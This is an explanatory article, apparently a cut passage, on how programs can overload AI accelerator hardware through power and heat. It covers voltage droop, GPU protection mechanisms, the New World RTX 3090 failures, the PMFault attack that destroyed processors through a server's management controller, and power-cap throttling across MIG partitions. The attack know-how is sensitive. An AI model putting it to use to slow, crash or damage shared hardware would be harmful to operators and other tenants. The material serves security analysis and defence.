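# Electrical and thermal denial-of-service attacks on AI hardware

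## How a program can overload the chip that runs it

An electrical or thermal denial-of-service attack uses the power a program draws and the heat it gives off to make computing hardware slow, unavailable or unreliable. The attacker does not have to break into anything, because the owner already allows him to run the program or send requests to it. Here the hardware is an AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure, also count when they are configured for neural networks.

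Accelerators make good targets because they already work close to their electrical limits. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues, 2026) puts the sustained power budget of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, at about 700 W. Legitimate programs can draw nearly that much. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that H100s in a supercomputer drew about 695 W while solving large systems of equations with the standard Linpack benchmark.

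### Where the power goes

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny length of wire. *EnergAIzer* (2026), a method for estimating GPU power, uses the standard formula for this dynamic power and adds the parts that do not depend on the work:

P = αCV²f + P(leakage) + P(board)

Here f is the clock frequency, V the supply voltage and C the capacitance, which is the charge the wires and transistors store per volt. The activity factor α is the share of the circuitry that switches in a typical clock cycle. Leakage is current that seeps through transistors even when they are off, and the board term covers the other components on the card. Leakage and similar power draws continue whenever the chip is on, so a GPU at 10% utilisation draws well over 10% of its peak power, as *Energy Calculus* (2026) points out.

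Voltage is squared in the formula. *The Joule Point* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) explains that transistors need a higher voltage to switch in time at a higher clock speed, so dynamic power can rise with the cube of the clock speed or faster. A GPU therefore protects itself mainly by lowering voltage and clock speed together. An ordinary customer usually cannot set V or f, and nobody can change C after the chip is made, but the customer's program does control α.

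The usual utilisation figure is a poor guide to α because it measures whether a unit is busy rather than how much switching goes on inside it. Apartsin and Aperstein found two workloads with the same throughput on the same GPU whose board power differed by a factor of 2.7. In *GROMACS Unplugged* (2025), a test that mainly streams data through memory settled just under 200 W on an Nvidia A100, and a program that computes pi stayed at or below 140 W on all four GPU models tested. Kuruppu and colleagues kept all 64 cores of a Tenstorrent Wormhole accelerator busy with matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. Full-precision arithmetic, which passes the numbers through the multiplier several times, forced the clock down to 57% of its nominal speed, compared with 86% for single-pass, low-precision arithmetic.

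Moving data also uses energy, even when it adds no time. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, studied large matrix multiplications on Nvidia's B200. The matrix circuits were busy for about 95% of cycles, but 17.9% of the energy went into fetching data in the background. When a chip is at its power cap (a limit on average draw), the time a job takes is roughly its energy divided by the cap. Liu and colleagues used this relation to speed programs up. Their version of one multiplication took 0.6% more clock cycles than the best version in Nvidia's library, but used 5.6% less energy and finished 5.19% sooner. By the same relation, a program that wastes energy runs slower even if it executes no extra steps.

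A chip's power draw depends partly on the values it processes, even when the operation is the same. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied 16,384-by-16,384 matrices on an A100 rated at 400 W. The GPU drew about 239 W when each matrix contained one repeated value and about 398 W when the values were random. They attribute the difference to logic gates using dynamic energy only when their inputs change from one cycle to the next, since a repeated value leaves most inputs unchanged. They tested this explanation by rearranging the data. Matrices that were half zeros drew as much power as fully random ones if the random values were spread evenly enough, but the draw fell steeply when a single repeated number replaced the random values in a row-and-column pattern.

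The effect on speed is less settled. Bhalachandra and colleagues saw a loss of only 4% with random values. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports a much bigger gap on the newer B300. One grouped multiplication took 31.1 milliseconds with ordinary random weights and 18.9 with zeros. A power limit could explain the gap, but the test recorded neither power nor clock speed, and the paper does not settle on a cause. Both experiments set the matrices directly. Someone who types text into a chatbot affects those matrices only through many layers of processing, so neither result shows that a chatbot user could choose values that slow the chip.

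A power virus is a program or input pattern that pushes a chip's switching power close to its worst case. Unlike a computer virus, it does not spread, and engineers write most of them. *DiffPower* (2026) lists the normal uses: checking cooling, stressing the power delivery and packaging, and confirming that a design has enough margin. Finding the true worst case is an NP-hard problem. In practice, no known method solves it exactly for a large chip, so designers settle for a good search. An attacker may not need such a search. If Linpack already brings an H100 to within 5 W of its power budget, a better-designed program can add very little to the average draw, but it can still change how sharply the draw rises and falls.

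### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a chip takes 700 W at 0.8 V. Current is power divided by voltage, so 875 amperes flow into it. (A real 700 W card delivers somewhat less to the processor, because memory and voltage conversion use part of the total.)

Nearly all of that power becomes heat. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) estimates the temperature at the transistors, called the junction temperature, as the temperature of the incoming coolant plus the product of the heat and a thermal resistance in degrees per watt. We assume a coolant temperature of 35 °C, a thermal resistance of 0.06 °C per watt, and an electrical resistance of 0.05 milliohms between the voltage regulator and the transistors.

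| | Program drawing 350 W | Program drawing 700 W |
|---|---|---|
| Current at 0.8 V | 437.5 A | 875 A |
| Rise above the coolant | 21 °C | 42 °C |
| Junction temperature | 56 °C | 77 °C |
| Voltage lost on the way in | 22 mV (2.7%) | 44 mV (5.5%) |

At 875 A, this resistance drops a twentieth of the supply voltage and turns about 38 W into heat before the current does any useful work, although a resistance this small would be negligible in most electronics. The temperature row depends on the coolant as much as on the program. If machines elsewhere in the building warm the incoming water by 10 degrees, the junction is 10 degrees hotter at the same power.

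### Voltage droop and resonance

The table assumes a steady load. When the load changes quickly, a second loss appears, because every wire has some inductance, a tendency to oppose changes in current. The total fall in voltage is approximately

ΔV = I × R + L × (dI/dt)

where R is the resistance of the supply path, L its inductance and dI/dt the rate at which the current changes. If the current in the example jumps by 200 A in 5 nanoseconds through one picohenry (a trillionth of a henry), the second term comes to 40 mV. Together with the 44 mV of resistive loss, that removes about a tenth of the supply. Engineers call the brief fall a voltage droop.

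Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a signal may arrive after the clock tick that should have captured it. The chip then stores a wrong value. *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops* (Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier GPU studies in which droops of 5 to 12% caused such timing errors. Manufacturers guard against these errors by setting the voltage higher than the circuits need, but power rises with the square of the voltage, so a 10% margin increases power use by about 20%.

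Droop gets worse when the load rises and falls at the supply network's natural frequency. The network's capacitors, which store charge locally, exchange energy with its inductance at a frequency of 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the inductance and C is the capacitance. Each surge then arrives while the voltage is already dipping from the one before, and the dips build up. Jiang and colleagues modelled the supply of an A100 and found two such resonances, at about 35 MHz (million cycles per second) and 1.5 MHz. In their simulation, a swing of roughly 100 W repeated at 10 kHz, far below both resonances, kept the droop between 45 and 80 mV. A swing of just 10 W at 35 MHz took it past 105 mV within four cycles. The simulated voltage started out 80 mV low from resistance alone, so resonance seems to account for the last 25 mV or so.

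Ordinary language models cause power swings near these frequencies without being designed to. In simulated runs of Google's Gemma 3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, Jiang and colleagues saw power oscillate mostly at 10 to 30 MHz. Most of the swings were about 10 W or less, though some reached 40 W. Twice in each run, the calculated voltage droop exceeded 100 mV, or 10% of the assumed supply voltage. A synthetic load tuned to the resonance produced roughly twice the droop of typical model code.

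It is uncertain how far this carries over to real chips. The supply model is scaled up from one for much older processors. Jiang and colleagues did measure power swings of about 113 W on a physical A100, but only at the slow rates that its power sensor can follow. When they ran the synthetic load near 47 MHz on the same hardware, its threads quickly fell out of step. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to a protection circuit stalling the chip. They checked for lost synchronisation in this test, but not for wrong answers. The most alarming figure, a 28% voltage droop on a modern workload, comes from an unnamed industry laboratory. It is the paper's only direct voltage measurement and the result reported in the least detail.

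The proposed remedy is to start groups of threads a few clock cycles apart so their surges don't line up. In simulation, this reduced the voltage droop by about 20% in ordinary matrix multiplications, and on hardware it added about 0.7% to the running time. It is suited to accidental resonance, but an attacker who writes their own code has no reason to use it.

### From nanoseconds to months

Voltage droop happens in nanoseconds. One cycle at 35 MHz lasts about 29 nanoseconds, but in tests by Jiang and colleagues, Nvidia's standard software interface reported power only about every 25 milliseconds, an interval nearly a million times longer. An operator's power graph can therefore look smooth while the chip's voltage swings.

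Power control works over milliseconds, and a cap on average power allows short bursts above the cap. In *FinGraV* (2024), a study of fine-grained GPU power measurement, power overshot during the first few executions of a heavy matrix multiplication, after which the chip's firmware automatically cut the clock speed (throttling). Control can also be looser at first, as when Liu and colleagues saw a B200 with a 1,000 W cap draw roughly 1,100 W for the first few hundred milliseconds after idling.

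Heat takes seconds to minutes. It has to travel from the transistors into the package, from there into the coolant and then, in a self-contained system such as the one in *HeatCache* (2026), through a radiator into the room. Every stage resists the flow and also stores heat. *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers* (2026) builds its forecasts on a heat balance that, without its separate term for memory, has the form

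C(th) × dT/dt = P − (T − T(ambient)) / R(th)

where C(th) is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the chip by one degree, and R(th) is the thermal resistance. After a jump in power the temperature rises quickly and then levels off. The product of R(th) and C(th) is the time constant, the time the chip needs to cover 63% of the rise.

*Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) reports time constants of 20 and 45 seconds for two workloads on the same laptop. With a 20-second constant, the chip in the worked example would go from 35 °C to about 62 °C in 20 seconds and reach 75 °C after a minute. Larger GPUs with better cooling can heat up and cool down faster. In *Thermal Analysis of 3D GPU-Memory Architectures with Boron Nitride Interposer* (2025), the temperature of a simulated GPU with stacked memory levelled off after about 10 seconds. *Kareus*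 (2026) found that a 5-second pause between energy measurements reliably brought the GPU below 32 °C. It needed the pauses because a hot chip leaks more current, so one program can raise the power consumption of the next.

Wear is slower still, with heat and high current changing the materials of a chip and its power supply, usually over months or years, and no single burst leaving a visible mark.

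### Four harms and three attackers

The mildest harm is slowdown, which can happen without an attacker. In a stress test of B300 GPUs in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, the power limiter was active in 99.3% of readings. The median clock fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and throughput fell by about 15%. Slowdown becomes an attack when one person's program slows down someone else's.

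An overload can shut the chip down abruptly, because a protection circuit cuts the power when current, voltage or temperature passes a hard limit. It can also cause an error that crashes the software. Wrong results are harder to notice, because a timing error can get past the chip's error correction while the program keeps running with a corrupted number. Overloading can also make the hardware fail earlier than it would under normal use, and the owner may never connect the failure to the program.

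An attacker's options depend on his access, a point that *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, makes about attacks on accelerators generally. A remote user has the least access. He sends prompts, images or other inputs to a model that someone else runs, and can influence how much computation each one triggers. A tenant runs his own programs on hardware that he shares with others or that belongs to someone else. He chooses the instructions, the data and the timing, which gives him substantial control over α and how abruptly it changes. *Bit2Watt* (2026), for example, used the training of GPT-2, a small language model, to vary the power that a GPU drew from its 12-volt supply lines.

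An intruder with administrator rights can also change the clock, the voltage or the safety limits. Islam and colleagues list voltage and clock manipulation among the standard ways to inject faults. But such an intruder could simply switch the machine off. Remote users and tenants are the main concern here, because they can do harm within the permissions they already have.

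## The protections in a GPU and its server, and cards that failed anyway

A GPU and the server around it have several protections against overload. The fastest act inside the chip within nanoseconds, and the last is the power supply, which can turn off the whole machine. Most of them protect the hardware by slowing it down or shutting it off, so an attacker who only wants to slow or stop a machine may only need to trigger them.

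| Protection | What it senses | How fast it acts | What it does | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droop detector | Supply voltage, or the delay it causes | Nanoseconds | Lengthens clock cycles briefly | Very little speed |
| Voltage guardband | Nothing | Always present | Keeps the voltage above the bare minimum | Part of the power budget |
| Board current limit | Current or power entering the card | Faster than the power cap | Cuts the clock sharply | Up to half the speed or more |
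| Power cap | Average power of the board | Milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds | Lowers clock and voltage | Speed, roughly in step with the overload |
| Thermal slowdown | Temperature of chip and memory | Soon after a threshold, but heating takes seconds or longer | Lowers the clock, then halves it | Up to half the speed or more |
| Thermal shutdown | Temperature of the chip | Only if slowdown has not cooled it | Turns the GPU off | The whole GPU |
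| Power supply cut-off | Current leaving the PSU | Almost at once for a short circuit, later for a mild overload | Turns off the output | Possibly the whole server |

The power supply is at the bottom because it is the last resort, although it can act faster than the thermal protections.

### Droop detectors and voltage guardbands

A droop detector monitors either the supply voltage or a chain of test gates that slows down as the voltage falls. When the voltage gets too low, the clock generator lengthens the next few cycles, which engineers call clock stretching. This gives signals time to arrive even though the transistors are switching more slowly. But the detector takes a moment to respond, so a very steep droop can cause timing errors before the clock slows.

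GPU makers publish little about these circuits. Nvidia's *NvmlClocksEventReasons* lists the reasons the company's software can give for a reduced clock. Voltage droop is not among them, so an operator cannot look up how often droop happens.

The best evidence for a protection circuit is indirect and comes from the A100 test in the previous section. The share of threads in step fell below 20% near 47 MHz, but the threads stayed together at 1 MHz and below and drifted apart only gradually at 70.5 MHz. If fast switching alone had been the cause, the effect should have been worse at 70.5 MHz than near 47 MHz. The pattern therefore supports a protection circuit, although nobody observed the circuit or measured the voltage.

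Jiang and colleagues estimate that this protection takes effect only after the first three to five swings, or about 60 to 110 nanoseconds at 47 MHz. They say the droop has passed 100 mV by then. The 100 mV figure comes from their simulation, which put the resonance at 35 MHz rather than 47 MHz, so the real chip evidently differs from the model.

The voltage guardband, the safety margin in the supply voltage, has to cover whatever the detector misses. Manufacturers cannot predict what customers will run, so they set it for the worst droop they think possible. On a GPU already at its power cap, the extra power this margin uses lowers the clock speed.

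Guardbands have become harder to provide as supply voltages have fallen. Jiang and colleagues describe a decline from 1.8 V in older manufacturing processes to 0.9 V in current ones and 0.7 V or less in future ones. A 100 mV droop is under 6% of a 1.8 V supply but about 14% of a 0.7 V supply.

Their own remedy is meant to reduce the droop itself by staggering the starts of warps, the GPU's standard bundles of threads. Each warp starts ten clock cycles after the one before. That delay is about 7 nanoseconds, a quarter of the simulated resonance's period. The power then rises gradually instead of in a single step.

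Jiang and colleagues report that their modified code reduces droop by up to 20% in ordinary matrix multiplication, but in one of their examples droop fell from about 70 mV to 50, which is closer to 30%. In grouped multiplications, which run several matrix products at once, the simulated droop fell from about 100 mV to 60. They also ran Gemma 3 with the modified code in vLLM, a program for serving language models, and droop fell at most of the input lengths they tried.

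The method requires changes to the code that launches the work, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that closed vendor libraries may not allow this. But a GPU maker could build the delay into its own libraries.

### Current limits and the power cap

The next protections work on the whole card. In its 2022 product brief for the H100 PCIe, the plug-in version of the H100, Nvidia gives a maximum of 350 W, half that of the 700 W version discussed earlier. The card first checks what its power cable can deliver, using two sense pins in the connector. With a cable rated for more than 300 W, it can draw the full 350 W. With a cable in the class below, it is limited to 310 W, and it does not support a supply of 150 W or less. This check prevents a mismatch between card and cable, but it does not measure the current once a program is running.

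A separate limit handles sudden overloads. Nvidia describes a "Fast Trigger" protection that reduces the core clock by a factor of two or more when power draw is too high. The company gives no threshold or response time. The reduction is crude, but because it responds to power directly, it does not have to wait for the chip to heat up.

AMD's accelerators have similar protections, but the way they report them varies by generation. AMD's *GPU violations*, a guide to its monitoring software, lists separate flags for current limits on the MI100 and MI200 series. For the MI300 series and later, the main categories are package power and the temperatures of the processor, its memory and its voltage regulators, plus an emergency limit for critical heat. An operator who has upgraded to these newer cards may not find a separate entry for excess current.

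The power cap is slower and more precise than an emergency cut, and it slows the chip much less. The GPU compares its measured draw with the limit and adjusts clock and voltage until the draw fits. This takes time, as with the B200 that ran about 10% over its cap for a few hundred milliseconds. If all of a chip's power were dynamic and rose with the cube of the clock speed, lowering the power from 350 W to 200 W would reduce the speed by only 17%. Real chips lose more speed because some of their power does not fall with the clock.

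Nvidia and AMD both let operators see how long a GPU has been throttling. Nvidia's counters record the time in microseconds for each cause, and AMD samples its counters every 100 milliseconds. AMD calls throttling heavy when it occurs more than 50% of the time. That percentage measures time, not lost work, so a GPU that spends half its time at a clock 10% lower loses about 5% of its speed. When several customers share a GPU, neither company's figures identify which program caused the throttling.

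A slowdown can also spread between GPUs. Nvidia's software has an optional setting called Sync Boost, which keeps a group of GPUs set up by an administrator at the highest clock speed they can all reach. If one GPU gets too hot or draws too much power, the others slow down too. The setting suits a job that would have to wait for its slowest GPU anyway, but is a poor choice where the GPUs serve different customers.

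### Thermal slowdown and shutdown

The H100 PCIe reports how many degrees remain before its software starts to slow it down, a margin that Nvidia calls T.Limit. The protections act in sequence as the margin runs out:

- at 0 °C, the software begins to lower the clock;
- at −2 °C, the hardware cuts the clock by 50%;
- at −5 °C, the hardware shuts the GPU down.

Only five degrees separate normal operation from shutdown. In the previous section's worked example, each watt warmed the chip by 0.06 °C, so about 83 W of extra heat, or coolant five degrees warmer, would raise its temperature by that much.

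If the cooling works, a program should still have difficulty heating a GPU to its shutdown point. That point is three degrees above the hardware slowdown, a difference of 50 W in the example, and halving the clock of a 700 W chip would normally cut its power by far more than that. A GPU that shuts down from heat has therefore probably lost some of its cooling as well. The H100 PCIe has no fan and depends on the server to blow air through its heat sink. The same is true of the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a newer server card for which Nvidia lists a power consumption of 400 to 600 W.

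An operator's own software can reduce service more than the chip's protection does. NVIDIA's *Runbook* describes a health check in NVSentinel, a system that looks after GPU servers in large clusters. If the check is on and one GPU passes its hardware slowdown threshold, NVSentinel treats it as a fatal fault and quarantines the entire server, so it gets no new jobs. In a server with eight GPUs, one hot GPU can therefore keep new jobs off seven healthy ones. Ordinary thermal throttling does not trigger the quarantine.

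The quarantine makes sense if a fan is failing, because more work would keep overheating the same GPU. Staff then put the GPUs under heavy load for 15 minutes to see whether the fault returns. If it does, Nvidia advises them to look for blocked air channels, failing fans or badly seated parts. The procedure does not include checking what the tenant was running. A tenant who deliberately pushed a poorly cooled GPU over the threshold would expose a real cooling problem, and repairing it would probably not reveal the tenant's intent.

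### The power supply

A server's PSU can send the GPUs a signal called a power brake before it cuts the power. Nvidia's cards respond by reducing their core clocks by a factor of two or more. This is useful when a server has two supplies and one fails. Suppose eight GPUs draw 350 W each and the rest of the server draws 1,000 W, for a total of 3,800 W. If the remaining supply can deliver only 3,000 W, it is 800 W short. If the brake brings each GPU down to 200 W, the total falls to 2,600 W and the server keeps running.

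If the signal comes too late or the reduction is too small, the supply shuts off its output to protect itself. PSUs usually tolerate a small overload briefly and react much faster to a short circuit, though the thresholds differ between models. The cut-off works even if the GPU doesn't respond, so it is a strong last defence for the wiring and the supply. For customers it is the worst outcome on the list, because every program on the server stops and loses any unsaved work. Some supplies also stay off until somebody resets them.

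### Who may change the limits

An ordinary program cannot change these settings. According to Nvidia's manual for its management tool, changing the power limit, fixing the clock speed or choosing a target temperature requires root, the operating system's administrator account. Even root can only set the power limit between a minimum and a maximum. On the H100 PCIe, the default of 350 W is already the maximum, so an administrator can lower the limit to 200 W but cannot raise it.

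Nvidia has taken a similar approach with a newer control on Rubin, a generation that follows Blackwell. An administrator can lower but not raise the clock speed that goes with each voltage. A slower clock at the same voltage gives signals more time to arrive, so this control can only add to the safety margin.

Someone with root access can still do harm within the permitted range. Lowering every GPU's power limit to the minimum would slow a server without triggering any protection, and the GPUs would report it as an ordinary power cap. A customer who runs a container on a shared server normally has no root access to the machine, but one who rents an entire physical server (known as bare metal) usually does.

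### FurMark

Programs that overload graphics cards existed before the current AI boom. FurMark, a free stress test from the late 2000s, draws a ring covered in dense fur, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy with very few pauses. Early versions could make some cards use more power than their makers had planned for, and AMD and Nvidia both described FurMark as a power virus.

AMD's first countermeasure was in the driver, which recognised FurMark by its file name and slowed it down. Users got round this by renaming the file. A list of forbidden programs is a weak defence anyway, because an attacker can write a program that is not on it.

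The companies then moved towards measuring the load itself. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 580, released in 2010, had circuits that monitored the current and voltage on each of the card's 12-volt supplies. At first, the driver used those readings only to slow down particular stress tests, including FurMark. AMD's Radeon HD 6900 series, introduced the same year, estimated power from the chip's activity and adjusted the clock for any program. Today's power caps also apply to any program, so one like FurMark normally just runs at the power limit.

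### The New World failures

In 2021, some GeForce RTX 3090 graphics cards died while their owners were playing a test version of Amazon's online game New World, even though power caps and thermal protections were standard by then. Many of the reports concerned cards from EVGA, which bought graphics chips from Nvidia and sold them on finished boards. EVGA received about two dozen dead cards, according to PC Gamer's *EVGA explains why some of its RTX 3090s were blowing up*. The company sent out replacements.

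EVGA told the magazine PCWorld that it had X-rayed the cards and found "poor workmanship" in the soldering around the MOSFETs, the power transistors that supply the chip, according to Wccftech's *Poor PCB Soldering Design Impacted EVGA’s GeForce RTX 3090 Graphics Cards*. All the cards came from an early production run in 2020. They made up significantly less than 1% of the RTX 3090s that EVGA had sold, though the company did not say how many cards that was.

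An earlier theory blamed the fan controller because monitoring programs showed it failing. According to TechSpot, EVGA rejected this theory and said that electrical noise on an internal communication line had made the programs show a false fault. EVGA later released an update that corrected the readings.

Bad soldering explains why these cards were weak, but not why they failed while running this game. The test version initially had no limit on its frame rate, the number of images it drew per second, and Amazon added one in an update. Notebookcheck describes PCWorld's theory that the rate jumped from 100 to more than 800 frames per second when players switched to a menu, causing a large voltage spike. The theory is plausible because a sudden change in load stresses the power transistors and their connections, but it is unconfirmed. EVGA did not explain what the game had to do with the failures.

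A poor solder joint could fail from overheating even if all of the card's protections work correctly. If one power transistor carries 25 A and the joint adds 2 milliohms of resistance, the joint produces 1.25 W of heat. On a card drawing 350 W, this is less than 0.4% of the total, too little to trigger a power cap, but it is concentrated in a tiny amount of solder. The temperature sensors in the GPU measure a different part of the board.

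If EVGA's account is right, the failures point to a defect in some boards, not a flaw in the design of Nvidia's chip. The small number of failed cards and their common production run support this explanation, because a design flaw in the chip should also have destroyed cards from later runs and other makers at a similar rate. But EVGA had an interest in blaming a small batch, could speak only for its own cards, and published no comparison with cards that survived the same game.

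A normal program was enough to make these cards fail, which is a concern for anyone renting out GPUs. The protections keep a sound board within its limits, but they cannot detect an unsound one. An attacker could not identify the weak cards in advance either, but might find some by running a harsh load on enough cards. The failure rate of consumer cards is a poor guide to that of data-centre GPUs, which have different boards and usually undergo different testing.

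### An intruder in the management controller

Some protections depend on other computers in the server working as intended. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, or BMC, a small separate computer that lets staff restart and repair the machine remotely. It keeps working when the main processor has crashed or is switched off. It is connected to many other parts, including, on some boards, the regulator that sets the main processor's voltage.

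Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, exploited that connection on a Supermicro server with an Intel Xeon processor. They assumed that the attacker had root access, but not physical access or the BMC's password. From the main operating system, they could send instructions through the BMC to the voltage regulator and switch off its over-current protection.

They then raised the processor's voltage to about 2.84 V for roughly a millisecond, well above its specified maximum of 1.52 V. The processor failed permanently within a few seconds. Chen and Oswald destroyed a second, identical processor the same way, then stopped because of the cost and waste. Two processors are a small sample, but the result leaves little doubt that software could destroy this hardware.

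Too little voltage caused a different kind of harm by removing the guardband. Chen and Oswald lowered the voltage while the processor was computing cryptographic signatures inside a protected area of memory. They got faults in 194 of 253 tests, and in 66 cases the wrong answer let them recover the secret key. Intel had earlier blocked a similar attack by disabling one way for software to lower the voltage, but that fix did not help here because the BMC reached the regulator by another route.

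On a server board from another manufacturer, ASRock, the researchers could not control the voltage precisely, but they could turn the regulator off. This crashed the server, and restarting it remotely caused an endless loop of failed starts. Someone had to disconnect the power by hand. Although nothing was broken, this would be far more disruptive than a normal crash for an operator with thousands of machines in a remote building.

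These experiments were on main processors, so they do not show that the same attack would destroy a GPU. On a GPU, the most exposed protections are those that an administrator or a management chip can adjust. For instance, the BMC usually controls the server's fans, which a passively cooled GPU relies on. An intruder who slowed them could make every GPU in the server throttle. The GPU's own thermal slowdown and shutdown should still work, since they respond to sensors on the card. The attack would cause an outage, but probably no lasting damage.

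A compromised card could also endanger the rest of the server. Chen and Oswald point out that plug-in cards can connect to the same internal communication line as the voltage regulator. On the Supermicro board this connection was off by default, but an owner could enable it without realising the risk. Malicious firmware on a graphics card might then do what the BMC did in their tests. Secure boot, which checks firmware when a device starts, makes such firmware harder to plant, and Nvidia lists it among the features of the H100 PCIe.

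Checking firmware would not have blocked every route that Chen and Oswald used. They could replace the BMC's software because its protection against tampering was weak, but they could also leave it unchanged and have it pass their instructions to the voltage regulator. Supermicro had designed its next generation of boards before it heard of the attack, and those boards closed both routes. Their BMC accepts only properly signed updates and blocks instructions to the regulator, and the main processor has no direct connection to the regulator.

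Chen and Oswald think a voltage limit built permanently into the regulator is the better long-term defence, because an intruder who finds a new way in still cannot exceed it. The Hacker News' *New Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Enables Remote Server Takeover and Bricking* (2025) reported one such way in, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC management software that let attackers bypass the login and take control of a server remotely. The flaw received a severity score of 10 out of 10.

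## Seven jobs on one GPU: throttling that crosses partitions

A GPU applies its power cap to the whole card, even when several customers share it. If their programs together draw more power than the cap allows, the card lowers the clock speed for all of them, including those that draw little.

Operators share GPUs because many programs leave much of the hardware idle. *Mosaic* (Strati, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a week-long study of an advertising service at Meta in which GPU utilisation stayed between 20% and 40%. The simplest way to share is time-slicing, where programs take turns on the whole GPU. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at once on different parts of the chip, but they all use the same memory and cache, and a fatal error in one also stops the others. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which Nvidia introduced with the A100, divides the hardware itself into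 up to seven instances.

### What MIG separates and what stays shared

A GPU computes in streaming multiprocessors (SMs), blocks of arithmetic units that can work independently. Each MIG instance has its own SMs, its own share of the memory and cache, and its own paths between them. NVIDIA (2024) tells cloud companies in its user guide that with MIG "one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". Its product page also describes the instances on its newer Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as securely isolated.

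MIG's separation works very well against some attacks. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) describes an attack under MPS that jams the part of an SM that loads data. A single attacking warp, placed on the same SM as part of the victim's program, made a matrix multiplication 750 times slower on an A100 and 557 times slower on an H100. MIG stops the attack because tenants in different instances never use the same SM.

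But tenants on a MIG GPU still share some resources. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) names two that they compete for: the PCIe link to the rest of the server and the last level of the cache used to translate memory addresses. Tenants also compete for power. According to NVIDIA's manual for its management tool, an administrator can set a power limit for a GPU or for a module that combines a GPU with other parts, such as a CPU. The tool has no power limit for a single instance.

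### An H100 with a 700 W limit

The clearest evidence that throttling crosses these partitions comes from Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*. They used an H100 with 96 GB of memory and a 700 W power cap. They ran one copy of a program on the whole GPU, then seven copies at once, each in its own instance with 16 SMs and about an eighth of the memory. They recorded power and clock speed every 20 milliseconds.

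| Program | One copy on the whole GPU | Seven copies in separate instances |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 500–650 W, no throttling | Exceeded 700 W, periodic throttling |
| Qiskit, a simulator of quantum computers | Reached 700 W, continuous throttling | Peaked at 670 W, no throttling |

The training result contradicts the promise that one client cannot affect another. Each copy had its own SMs and memory, but their combined power draw slowed the clock for all seven. An equal share of the power cap would be 100 W per instance, which a tenant can exceed without doing anything unusual. Schieffer and colleagues do not say why a single copy drew less. Training such a small model probably leaves parts of a large GPU idle, and seven copies use those parts.

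Qiskit showed the opposite effect because its speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Each instance could read and write at most 406 GiB per second, so all seven together had about 90% of the undivided GPU's bandwidth. Schieffer and colleagues attribute the lower power to this division of bandwidth. Sharing a GPU can therefore cause or end throttling, depending on what the tenants run.

This study of efficiency involved no attacker. The seven tenants were copies of the same ordinary program, and nobody measured how much the throttling slowed any of them. Comparing their speed with that of a single copy would not have isolated the effect of throttling, because dividing the GPU also changes the speed. The seven smallest instances leave 20 of the H100's 132 SMs unused. Qiskit's total throughput fell by up to 5% when copies shared the GPU instead of taking turns, even though the seven-instance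 run had no throttling.

### How much speed a tenant could lose

Schieffer and colleagues give clock speeds for only one case, Qiskit running alone on the whole GPU, where throttling lowered the clock by 8.3%, from 1,980 to 1,815 MHz. If a program's speed were proportional to the clock speed, a ten-hour job would take about 55 minutes longer.

Many programs would lose less performance, because a lower SM clock does not slow the memory to the same extent. *Minos* (2026) reports that limiting the clock to 1,300 MHz on GPUs that otherwise ran at 2,100 MHz, a 38% cut, reduced performance by 34%, 20% or 11%, depending on the workload. If those losses shrink in proportion to the cut, an 8.3% lower clock would reduce performance by about 2% to 7%.

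When the clock falls, heavy arithmetic slows by a similar percentage. *DWDP* (2026) measured a language model's attention step, which works out how the words in a text relate to one another, while the same GPU exchanged data with others. The extra activity pushed the GPU over its power limit. When the clock fell by 20.2%, the step took 22.6% longer, and when it fell by 3.7%, the step took 4.9% longer. The researchers found little sign that competition for the cache, the memory or the links between GPUs was responsible. But both activities belonged to one job, so this was not a case of one tenant slowing another.

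Periodic throttling slows a training job less than continuous throttling does. But the average slowdown could understate the effect on a chatbot that has to answer within a fixed time, because even a short slowdown may make some answers late.

### Measured slowdowns between neighbours

No published experiment appears to have put a deliberately power-hungry program in one MIG instance and measured a victim in another. The closest is an older experiment that used MPS. In *iGniter*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran image-recognition models on V100 GPUs rented from Amazon. In one test they ran up to five identical models at once, each with 20% of the GPU. In another they gave two models half the GPU each, kept the workload of one fixed, and increased the number of images the other processed at a time from 1 to 32. Across the two tests, the time to process a request rose by 0.8% to 35%.

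The two-model test is closer to an attack, since only the neighbour's workload changed. ResNet-50 ran a fixed workload while its neighbour processed images in larger batches. The neighbour's power draw rose from 108 to 156 W for one model and from 139 to 179 W for another, and ResNet-50 took 6% to 14% longer per request. Xu and colleagues also observed that the clock began to fall once the GPU reached its power limit.

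This shows that a neighbour can slow a victim, but not how much of the slowdown comes from power. The neighbour also took up more of the shared cache, and Xu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to both. MIG would remove the competition for cache but not for power, so the slowdown between MIG instances would probably be smaller.

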